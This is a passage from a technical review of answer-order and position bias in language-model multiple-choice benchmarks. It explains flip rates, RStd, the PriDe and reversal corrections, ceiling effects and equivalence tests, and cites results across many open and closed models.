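Real models can also have nearly the same pooled SD with opposite combinations of flip rate and skew, as Qwen 2.5 72B did on questions about everyday physical tasks and Llama 3.2 3B did on logic questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the US law school admission test, small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers after a reshuffle. About as many answers became wrong as became right, so accuracy barely changed.

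Ok and colleagues compared base models with the releases that developers made by training them further. When the pooled SD and the flip rate both changed by more than sampling error, they moved in opposite directions in 16% of comparisons. A release can therefore look more biased by its letter counts while changing its answers less often, because a larger share of its remaining flips go in the same direction.

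### How accuracy limits flips

Accurate models have little room to flip. Suppose that a tester asks N questions in K orders each and that A is the accuracy over all NK answers. The model then gives NK(1 − A) wrong answers. Each flipping question has at least two different choices, only one of which can be correct, so it uses up at least one wrong answer. The number of flipping questions can't exceed the number of wrong answers:

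FL ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

For four options, the limits are as follows.

| Accuracy | K(1 − A) | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.20 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 98% | 0.08 | 8% |

Below 75% accuracy, the cap does not limit the flip rate. A model reaches the cap only if it gives exactly one wrong answer to each flipping question and answers the others correctly in every order. A model that answers "A" in every order gets that question wrong three times, so at 95% accuracy a model that flips only in this way could have a flip rate of at most about 7%.

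A new version that scores 98% where the old one scored 95% may have a lower flip rate simply because it makes fewer errors. High scores also make any remaining bias hard to detect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

A model's accuracies in any two rotations can differ by no more than its flip rate, because questions that never flip are either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation.

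### RStd and the answer key

A standard measure of order sensitivity is now RStd, the standard deviation of recalls, where a letter's recall is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer has that letter. Zheng and colleagues used this measure to separate the effect of answer letters from the effect of answer positions. They preferred it to counting how often a model picks each letter because an answer key with too many Cs makes those counts uneven even for a perfect model.

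When each question is asked in only one order, however, RStd compares different questions at each letter. Hanna and Feng showed this by having GPT-4.1 mini rate each option from 0 to 100 in a separate prompt. The model never saw a list, so position could not affect its ratings, yet its RStd was 3.2 points. Part of the imbalance came from "all of the above" answers, which were clustered at D and make little sense when rated alone. Leaving out questions where such an answer was correct raised accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%, close to the other letters' range of 83.5–86.6%.

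Researchers can correct for order sensitivity by placing the correct answer to every question at each letter in turn. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 74.2% at C to 60.9% at D.

Under cyclic reordering, RStd splits in the same way as the pooled SD. A question that never flips adds the same amount to every letter's recall, so all of the imbalance comes from flipping questions, and

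RStd = FL × std(h)

where h(j) is the accuracy on flipping questions when the correct answer is at letter j. A low RStd can therefore accompany a high flip rate. When Hanna and Feng let Llama 3.1 8B reason briefly before answering MMLU questions, its RStd dropped from 5.6 to 0.8 points, which looks like a cure. Its flip rate only went from 54.7% to 53.3%. Dividing one by the other gives a std(h) that fell from about 0.10 to 0.015. The model still changed its answer on more than half of the questions, but its accuracy no longer depended much on the letter.

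The distinction may also explain an apparent conflict about GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues, using RStd, traced its imbalance mainly to letters. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, asked each question twice and counted how often the choice changed. On MMLU, a slightly later release of the model changed 24% of its choices when they reversed only the letters and 31% when they reversed the options with their letters attached. Moving options can change many choices in different directions, leaving little net imbalance. Some changes may also be due to chance, since the counts do not subtract how often the choice changes when the identical question is repeated.

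### Dividing out a letter prior

Most corrections belong to one of two families. One is prior correction, which estimates how strongly a model favors each letter and removes that preference from its answers. The best-known example is PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It estimates the preference from real questions, whereas the "N/A" method from 2021 uses an empty prompt.

1. Draw a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and ask each one in all K rotations, recording the probability of every letter.
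2. For each sampled question, take the geometric mean of each letter's K probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the letter prior for that question.
3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Ask every remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the average prior, and choose the letter with the highest result. For the sampled questions, average each option's probability over the rotations instead.

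Step 2 assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the prior for that letter times the probability the model assigns to the content beside it. A full rotation pairs every letter once with the content of every option. The content probabilities therefore have the same product for every letter and cancel, leaving the prior.

Suppose the planet question has only two options. With Mercury at A, the model gives A 90% and B 10%, or odds of 9 to 1. With Venus at A, it gives A 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The model replies "A" both times, so its answer flips from Mercury to Venus. The geometric mean of the odds is √(9 × 4) = 6, so the prior favors A by 6 to 1. Dividing 9 by 6 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for Mercury. Dividing 4 by 6 gives odds of 2 to 3 for Venus, which is also 1.5 to 1 for Mercury, so the corrected answer is Mercury in both orders.

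The correction works perfectly here because the example uses the question's own prior. PriDe applies an average prior, which might be only 3 to 1. The corrected odds would then be 3 to 1 for Mercury in one order and 4 to 3 for Venus in the other, so the answer would still change with the order.

With four options and a 5% sample, the method averages 1.15 requests per question, compared with 4 for a full rotation. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated prior was stable for samples of 2% to 20%. A prior from one subject also worked reasonably well in others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. This transfer result is more encouraging than the low transfer rates Bhatt and Ivanova found under a stricter standard. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not return probabilities at the time, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 replies per prompt.

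### Combining an order with its reversal

In aggregation, the other family of methods, the tester asks the same question in several orders and combines the replies. Wei and colleagues proposed a version that needs only two requests. The tester asks the question with the answers in the given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each answer's content, and chooses the answer with the largest product. In the two-planet example, Mercury gets 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and Venus gets 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, so the tester chooses Mercury. On MMLU, this method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.5 points over the average of the two separate orders.

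Reversing the order swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C. Multiplying the probabilities from the two orders adds their logarithms, so each option receives the letter preferences of both its positions. Ok and colleagues worked out which preferences cancel. If a model adds 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log scores of A, B, C and D, both pairs sum to zero and the preference disappears. If it favors only A, adding 3, −1, −1 and −1, then A and D sum to 2 while B and C sum to −2, so the options in the outer positions keep an advantage. In the four-option tests, on average about half of a model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained after this correction.

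### What the corrections did in 41 models

Ok and colleagues tested 41 models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two, four or ten options. They took each model's most probable letter as its answer.

Before any correction, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 over all combinations of model and question set. The cap explains part of this, and on two-option questions it could explain all of it. But on four-option sets with accuracy of 75% or lower, where the cap imposed no limit, the correlation was still −0.88. Positional skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) and instead followed the model's letter prior.

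Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. In a typical case, the gap between those probabilities was smaller for a randomly chosen flipping question than for a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every rotation, so the gap doesn't merely reflect whether the model knows the answer. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion that order determines the answer when the leading options are close, although a correlation cannot prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

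To see whether a correction removes flips, the researchers applied it separately to each rotation and compared the corrected choices. For the reversal method, they paired each rotation with its own reverse. The table covers questions with at least three options and gives the changes in flip rate and skew as geometric means.

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal | PriDe, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
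| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in positional skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answer | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the rotation | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 points | +2.9 points |
| Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 points | +6.6 points |

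PriDe mainly changed which letters the model chose when its answers were unstable. On questions that had flipped before the correction, the share of answers on the model's favorite letter dropped from 35% to 23%. But 3.5% of all questions stopped flipping while 2.7% started, so the share that flipped fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Reversal stopped flips on 16% of questions and caused them on only 1%.

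Reversal and PriDe both reduced RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, but reversal is better for ranking models. Reordering the options can swap two models' ranks only if it changes some of their answers, and PriDe leaves nearly all of those answers unstable. Using both methods narrowed the gap between letters further but did not improve the rankings more than reversal alone did.

The choice of measure can also affect whether a method that changes the model itself appears to work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes additional training that reduced how often answers changed between orders but did not improve a measure based on the overall distribution of answer letters.

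### When a stable answer is wrong

After aggregation, 39% of the questions whose answers stopped flipping under reversal settled on a wrong answer (bottom row of the results table). In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option most often across the rotations and their reversals. In about two in five, the model had been wrong in every rotation before the correction, so it had only been moving between wrong options, and settling on one did not reduce its accuracy. Accuracy rose overall, but it would be a mistake to treat agreement between orders as evidence that an answer is correct.

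In a more extreme experiment, Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions in its own words without seeing the options, then used software to match each answer to the most similar option. The flip rate was zero by design, but accuracy was 47%, compared with 82% for ordinary lettered questions.

Averaging over answer orders improves accuracy more when a model is more sensitive to order. Liusie and colleagues averaged probabilities over all 24 orders of the answer options in reading-comprehension questions. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, while that of FlanT5 11B, which was much less sensitive to order, rose from 88.8% to 88.9%. Adjusting the letter probabilities to be even on average, without combining orders, raised Llama 2's accuracy only to 61.9%.

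*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models graded texts on a five-point scale. In 8 of 12 comparisons, ten judgments with the scores listed in balanced orders agreed better with human graders than ten judgments with the scores in one fixed order. The benefit appeared mainly in the models with the strongest position bias. Both methods used ten judgments, so the benefit cannot have come merely from asking more often.

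### What changes with closed models

All 41 models in the main experiment are open-weight, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the correlation with accuracy and the effects of the corrections may not hold for much larger commercial models. Those models' replies also vary randomly. Ok and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the most probable letter, which let them assume that an exact repeat would give the same answer and attribute every flip to the reordering.

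The researchers ran a smaller test on three closed OpenAI models, using 535 MMLU questions in four rotations and sending the original order twice.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Changed answers between two identical prompts | Changed answers between two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

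Much of GPT-6 Luna's 34% flip rate appears to be random variation. Answers have more chances to change across four requests than across two, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Reordering changed Luna's answers more often than repetition did, and the difference was statistically clear but only about 4 percentage points. The test found no clear effect of order for the other two models.

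A flip rate for a closed model therefore means little unless the same prompts are also repeated unchanged. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that process both text and images, subtracts the flip rate for repeated prompts from the rate for reordered ones. The subtraction is fair only if both rates come from the same number of requests.

Closed models can still have strong position preferences when they lack a basis for choosing. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the answer options for legal questions without the questions. It chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 12% when every correct answer was at A to 65% when every correct answer was at D. This is little evidence of how often order changes its answers when it can read the question, but it shows that a weak order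 effect in ordinary use does not imply a weak underlying preference.

Corrections are also harder because PriDe and the reversal method need letter probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not provide, and estimating them from many replies to each prompt is expensive. Wei and colleagues suggested a substitute that uses only written answers. The tester finds the letter the model chooses most often overall, accepts replies with any other letter, and replaces each reply with the favored letter with the model's answer to the reversed question. For Google's PaLM 2, when both letters and places changed, this method raised accuracy by no more than 1.1 points on any of six question sets and lowered it by 5.8 points on a set with two options.

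A majority vote over all rotations is simpler and more dependable, but it requires four requests per four-option question. Hanna and Feng found that it raised MMLU accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The vote produces one answer per question, so its flip rate over those rotations is always zero, and the tester has to keep the individual replies to measure the model's order sensitivity.

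## Answer order and capability on questions with a correct answer

In tests by Ok and colleagues, more accurate models changed their answers less often when the order of the options changed, but the largest of their 41 open-weight models had 72 billion parameters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The smallest model had far more position bias than the others, but among the rest, size made little consistent difference in English. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusions, which were that larger models have much less position bias and that models which reason at length before answering are "nearly immune" to it.

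### Putting every correct answer at the same letter

Li and colleagues ran MMLU's roughly 14,000 English four-option questions four times. The correct answer was always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. A model unaffected by answer order would score the same in every run. Because the letters stayed in alphabetical order, the gap between a model's best and worst runs measures label bias and position bias together.

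The tests covered five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, two successive versions from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All ran at temperature 0 without thinking mode, a built-in setting for long reasoning. The models either gave a letter directly or reasoned step by step first, and the prompt contained either five examples or none. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, five examples | Average |
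|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

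Qwen3 32B has a lower average than any of the three largest systems, and the lowest overall. Qwen3 235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3 8B when the models answered directly without examples. A shortage of questions can't explain such differences, since the standard error of a 90% score on 14,000 questions is only about 0.25 percentage points.

DeepSeek's newer version did not improve on average either, with a gap of 4.6 points against 4.0 for its predecessor, but the direction of the change depended on the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, the gap fell from 3.4 to 1.5 points, while with direct answers it rose from 1.6 to 8.1. Two testers who each used a different one of these prompts would therefore disagree about whether the newer version had improved.

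Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect than model size. In prompts without examples, it narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left it unchanged for GPT-5.2 and widened it for DeepSeek-V3.2. With this method, the gap also shrank roughly with model size, from about 5 points in the two smallest models to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4.

The examples could also add bias. Li and colleagues suggest that some letters may have been correct more often than others in the examples. This fits with earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent answer in its examples. When Li and colleagues added worked examples to the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 to 8.1 points, the largest of the eight models under that method, although they describe the influence of examples on the largest models as marginal.

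Both the gap and RStd can be small even when many answers change. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-V4's gap of 1.5 points could come from a flip rate of 3%, if accuracy on the questions that flip differs by 50 points between the best and worst letter. It could also come from a flip rate of 30% and a 5-point difference.

### Other languages

For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, Li and colleagues used a translated version of MMLU, with 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They used only the step-by-step prompt without examples. The average in the next table leaves out English.

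| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish | Non-English average | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
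| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

DeepSeek-V4 is clearly better than V3.2 in the four non-English languages. Its average gap across them is 2.6 points, compared with 8.9 for V3.2, and it improved in all four. With the same step-by-step prompt, it improved in English too. The English average of 4.6 is not directly comparable with the non-English average because it also includes direct answers.

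GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, which is larger than the smallest Qwen3 model's, but its gaps in the other three languages are between 4 and 6 points. Qwen3 32B has a similar outlier of 29.5 points in Arabic. Chance cannot produce gaps this large on 1,425 questions. If a model were right or wrong at random on a tenth of them, its expected gap would be about 0.9 points. Li and colleagues don't explain the two outliers. The models may actually choose certain letters more often in these languages, or the software may have failed to extract the letter from some replies. Either way, a tester can't assume that a model with a small gap in English will have a small gap in another language.

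### A threshold more than a slope

Li and colleagues also gave the models twenty documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and tested that document in five positions. The gap in accuracy between positions, averaged over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, was 8.0 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. The six models in between, which had from 8 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, had gaps of 3.2 to 4.1 points, and DeepSeek-V4's gap was no smaller than V3.2's.

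*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about videos. Across ten model configurations, the preference for A fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation was no longer statistically significant without one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, and the more capable models showed no trend. A correlation across a wide range of models can come mostly from a few very weak ones, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when one capable version replaces another.

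### Does longer reasoning remove the bias?

For multiple-choice questions, the claim that thinking models are "nearly immune" is based on two models from one company. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across letters with thinking mode on. V4 was already nearly even without it, so it had little room to improve. V4's accuracy dropped in thinking mode, and Li and colleagues suspect this was because it overthought simple questions.

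On the document task, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not cited the most relevant document. Reasoning may therefore reduce order effects partly by making the model compare all the material before it answers.

There is contrary evidence, but only in a summary on the website NeuronFeed. Researchers interrupted the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, then let it continue. The later they interrupted it, the more often it switched to an option in a position it favored, rising from 16% to 32%. The full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, had a bias score of only 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of questions where it reasoned longest. Models tend to reason longer on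 hard questions, so the second result may reflect difficulty more than length. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the first result, which suggests that a long chain of reasoning can itself drift towards a position.

### One reshuffle of a law school test

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* directly compares strong and weak models that all reason before answering. It covers 1,037 questions from ten past tests, with five options each. The researcher ran every question once with the options in their original order and once in a reshuffled order that was the same for all models.

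| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reshuffled | Right only in original order | Right only after reshuffle | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
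| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

The study counts the first six as frontier models, though newer models have since overtaken them all. These six models' answers changed between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, compared with 25% to 30% for the two small models. These figures are lower than flip rates because they leave out switches from one wrong option to another. This omission matters most for the small models, which give many more wrong answers.

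The small models learned to produce the same kind of step-by-step reasoning as DeepSeek-R1 by imitating it, so reasoning alone doesn't make answers stable. The study also switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy by about 3 points. But it didn't reshuffle the answers with thinking off, so it can't show how much of these two models' stability came from thinking.

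A random reshuffle also can't identify a preference for particular letters. A model without position bias would produce nearly equal gains and losses like those in the table. So would a model that favors A, if the reshuffle moved correct answers to A as often as away from it.

### What the equivalence test establishes

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they do not, the difference may be tiny, or there may have been too few questions to detect it. The LSAT study therefore also used an equivalence test called TOST ("two one-sided tests"), which assumes that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin and checks whether the data rule that out.

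The tester first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, here 2 percentage points. The tester then runs two tests, one to rule out that reshuffling lowers accuracy by 2 points or more, and one to rule out that it raises accuracy by 2 points or more. The tester calls the two scores equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5% error level, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

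The paired counts show how this works. If b questions are right only in the original order and c only after the reshuffle, the difference in accuracy over N questions is (c − b)/N, and its standard error is approximately

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N

For GPT-5, the difference is −0.1 points with a standard error of 0.2, so the interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.3, well within the 2-point margin. For R1 Distill 7B, the difference is +0.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the interval runs from −2.0 to +3.6. So many of its answers changed in both directions that 1,037 questions are too few to rule out a real difference of more than 2 points.

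GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on the whole set and on both of its sections, logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The two small models failed all three tests. Passing means only that the scores are close, so with ten times as many questions, R1 Distill 7B might also pass while still switching between right and wrong answers on 30% of them.

Many of the small models' changes were probably random. In a separate experiment in the study, each model received the same prompt five times. R1 Distill 7B gave five identical answers on only 35.3% of the questions. When five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ, so at least 26% of all its pairs must have differed. That is close to the 30% after a reshuffle, although the two measures differ slightly because only the repeats count switches between wrong options. GPT-5 gave five identical answers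 on 92.8% of questions, so at least 2.9% of its pairs differed. The reshuffle therefore provides no sign of an order effect beyond chance in either model.

### When a test is too easy to show a bias

When a model gets nearly every question right, the order of the options can change few of its answers. This loss of information at high scores is called a ceiling effect. Tamba (2026) argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* that it undermines claims that the best models are free of position bias. Tamba writes that the absence of a signal on an easy test "should be read as not measurable, not unbiased."

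Tamba tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, asking each question in all 24 orders of its four options. The 24,000 requests amount to 50 questions per subject for each model. Tamba publicly recorded the predictions before seeing half of the data, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards.

Tamba found statistically detectable position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Among the weaker of these models, accuracy declined steadily as the correct answer moved from A to D, which Tamba attributes to the effort of processing a longer list. In a narrow range of more capable models, accuracy dropped mainly when the correct answer was at D, which Tamba attributes to ambiguous content. Both explanations are interpretations of the accuracy patterns.

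An example shows why the upper limit arises. Tamba used a chi-squared test, which adds up how far the observed counts are from those expected if position made no difference:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a model answers 50 questions in all 24 orders and is right 97% of the time. It makes 36 errors in 1,200 replies, or an expected 9 for each position of the correct answer if position has no effect. If the errors are instead split 16, 8, 6 and 6, accuracy ranges from 94.7% to 98.0% across positions, but χ² is 7.79, just below the usual threshold of 7.81. The test would miss a gap of more than 3 points. In practice it would be even less reliable, because the 24 replies to each question are not independent.

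The same example shows that a large enough set of questions can reveal a small bias even when accuracy is above 95%. On Li and colleagues' 14,000 questions, a model with 97% accuracy would make about 420 errors per run. A gap of one percentage point between two letters would be 140 errors, which any reasonable test would detect. But a large set can't show how the model would behave on harder questions, where many more answers are in doubt.

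Tamba attributes the lower limit of 60% to processing load, whose general effect hides differences between subjects below that level. Weak models can still have an obvious position bias. Llama 30B, for example, did far better on MMLU with the correct answers at A than at D.

Four models and five subjects provide little evidence for an exact range. Tamba also relies on an earlier companion paper for the ceiling effect. The general objection does not depend on the exact limits, because high accuracy arithmetically caps the number of flips.

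The objection applies more to some models in Li and colleagues' comparison than to others. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured an MMLU accuracy of 61% for Qwen3 1.7B and 79% for Qwen3 8B, so both had plenty of room to change their answers. Tamba places all frontier models above the detectable range on the standard test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports slightly lower scores, which routinely exceed 90%. Either way, part of the difference between small and large models comes from how many questions each still gets wrong.

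Adding wrong options can bring down near-perfect scores. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) had models find the one misspelled sentence among a hundred Korean sentences. They argue that near-perfect scores on short lists can conceal shortcuts. Asking harder questions can also lower scores.

### Harder questions in eight orders

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked hard questions with the answer options in up to eight orders. Their main set contains 1,200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA and 500 from law examinations, with 4 to 32 options each. They also used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and all 198 from GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions with four options each.

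The researchers presented the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each option kept its identifying letter, so only its position changed. They also sent every question eight times in the original order to measure random variation.

The test covered six current language models at low reasoning effort and two versions of Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe that chooses among the options it receives and writes no text. On the main set, the six language models scored about 56% to 72%, well below the maximum, and each model's accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 points across the eight answer orders.

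Many individual answers still changed. After the answer order was reversed, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a different option on 170 of the 1,700 questions. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong options on 52, for a net gain of six. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, changed 620 choices, for a net gain of 26 correct answers.

Most of this instability in the language models was random. Over eight requests, reordering the answers raised the share of questions with at least one changed choice by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points compared with repeating an identical prompt. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, changed its choice on 46.3% of questions when the prompt stayed the same and on 51.1% when the answer order varied.

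This comparison could understate the effect of order in a model whose answers often vary between identical prompts. If a model chooses an option 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, eight identical prompts would produce at least one change of answer 94% of the time. Four prompts in each order would raise this to 99.6%, so even a very strong order effect would add only about 5 points. With three requests, the same effect would raise the figure from 63% to 79%. Song and colleagues also compared three requests and found increases of 0.6 to 6.6 points, no larger than with eight. Hidden order effects as strong as the one in this example are therefore unlikely to be common in these models.

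Jev, by contrast, changed its choice about 26 percentage points more often when the answers were reordered than when the question was simply repeated, and the newer version, 1.14, was no better than 1.13. Both scored only about 50% on the main set, but reordering also affected them on easier questions. On MMLU-Pro, where they averaged about 86%, versions 1.13 and 1.14 lost 8.7% and 10.2% of their initially correct answers at least once when the order varied, compared with 1.1% and 2.7% when it did not. On GPQA Diamond, the losses were 16.4% and 22.1% with reordering and 4.1% and 7.1% with repetition.

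Among the language models, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 3.3% of its initially correct answers on GPQA Diamond over the eight orders, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 21.7% and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 44.9%. Some of these losses must be random variation. The percentages can't be compared with the LSAT figures, because those come from only two orders, which gave answers fewer chances to change.

Song and colleagues also tested twelve public imitations of Jev. These always take the most probable option, and on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond each gave the same answer to all eight identical prompts. Reordering the options still made 8.6% to 45.0% of their initially correct answers wrong on MMLU-Pro and 23.7% to 66.7% on GPQA Diamond. Comparing the decision models with the language models doesn't isolate the cause, because they differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

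### How much of the decline is real

On the LSAT questions, GPT-5 changed between right and wrong answers less often than R1 Distill 7B when the answer order changed, mainly because it missed fewer questions. R1 Distill 7B missed 599 of the 1,037 questions in at least one of the two orders, and 308 of these in only one order. GPT-5 missed 15, and 5 of these in only one order. R1 Distill 7B therefore changed between right and wrong on about 62 times as many questions. The difference in the number of missed questions accounts for a factor of 40, and the difference in how often the missed questions were missed in only one order accounts for a factor of 1.5.

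Even the factor of 1.5 is uncertain, because it is based on five questions. The other frontier models gave mixed results. Of the questions each model missed, the share it missed in only one order was 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 51% for both small models. The share was 62% to 70% for QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so three of the six frontier models were less consistent than the small ones on the questions they had trouble with. Nearly all of the decline on this test is due to high scores.

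Harder questions provide better evidence of a real improvement. On Song and colleagues' main question set, six language models had accuracies of 56% to 72%, which left ample room for their answers to change, yet reordering added at most about 7 points to their random variation. Ok and colleagues' small models, whose answers did not vary randomly, changed their answers on an average of 38% of questions over four rotations. The two studies used different questions and methods, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

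However, greater capability does not guarantee the improvement. Song and colleagues also compared the models on 487 questions that every model had answered correctly in the original order, so that no model was tested on easier questions than another.

| Model | Still correct in all eight orders |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% |
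| Jev 1.13 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 84.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.6% |

The best models kept almost all of their correct answers, while GLM-5.3-Flash, released in the same period, lost three in ten. The table's figures include random variation, which was large in GLM-5.3-Flash and small in Jev. GLM-5.3-Flash's low score therefore mainly reflects generally unreliable answers, whereas Jev's reflects sensitivity to order. A new version that scores higher will often be less sensitive to order, but testers have to measure the size of the improvement on questions that are still difficult for it.

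## Order effects when models judge between two texts

Developers often use one language model to judge the work of others. In pairwise judging, the judge model receives a question and two replies and picks the better reply. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, select training data and filter research ideas. Most of these comparisons have no answer key, so testers can't measure how accuracy changes with the position of the correct answer. They can still run a swap test, in which they show the judge the same two texts in both orders and check whether the same text wins.

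### A weaker model that "beat" ChatGPT

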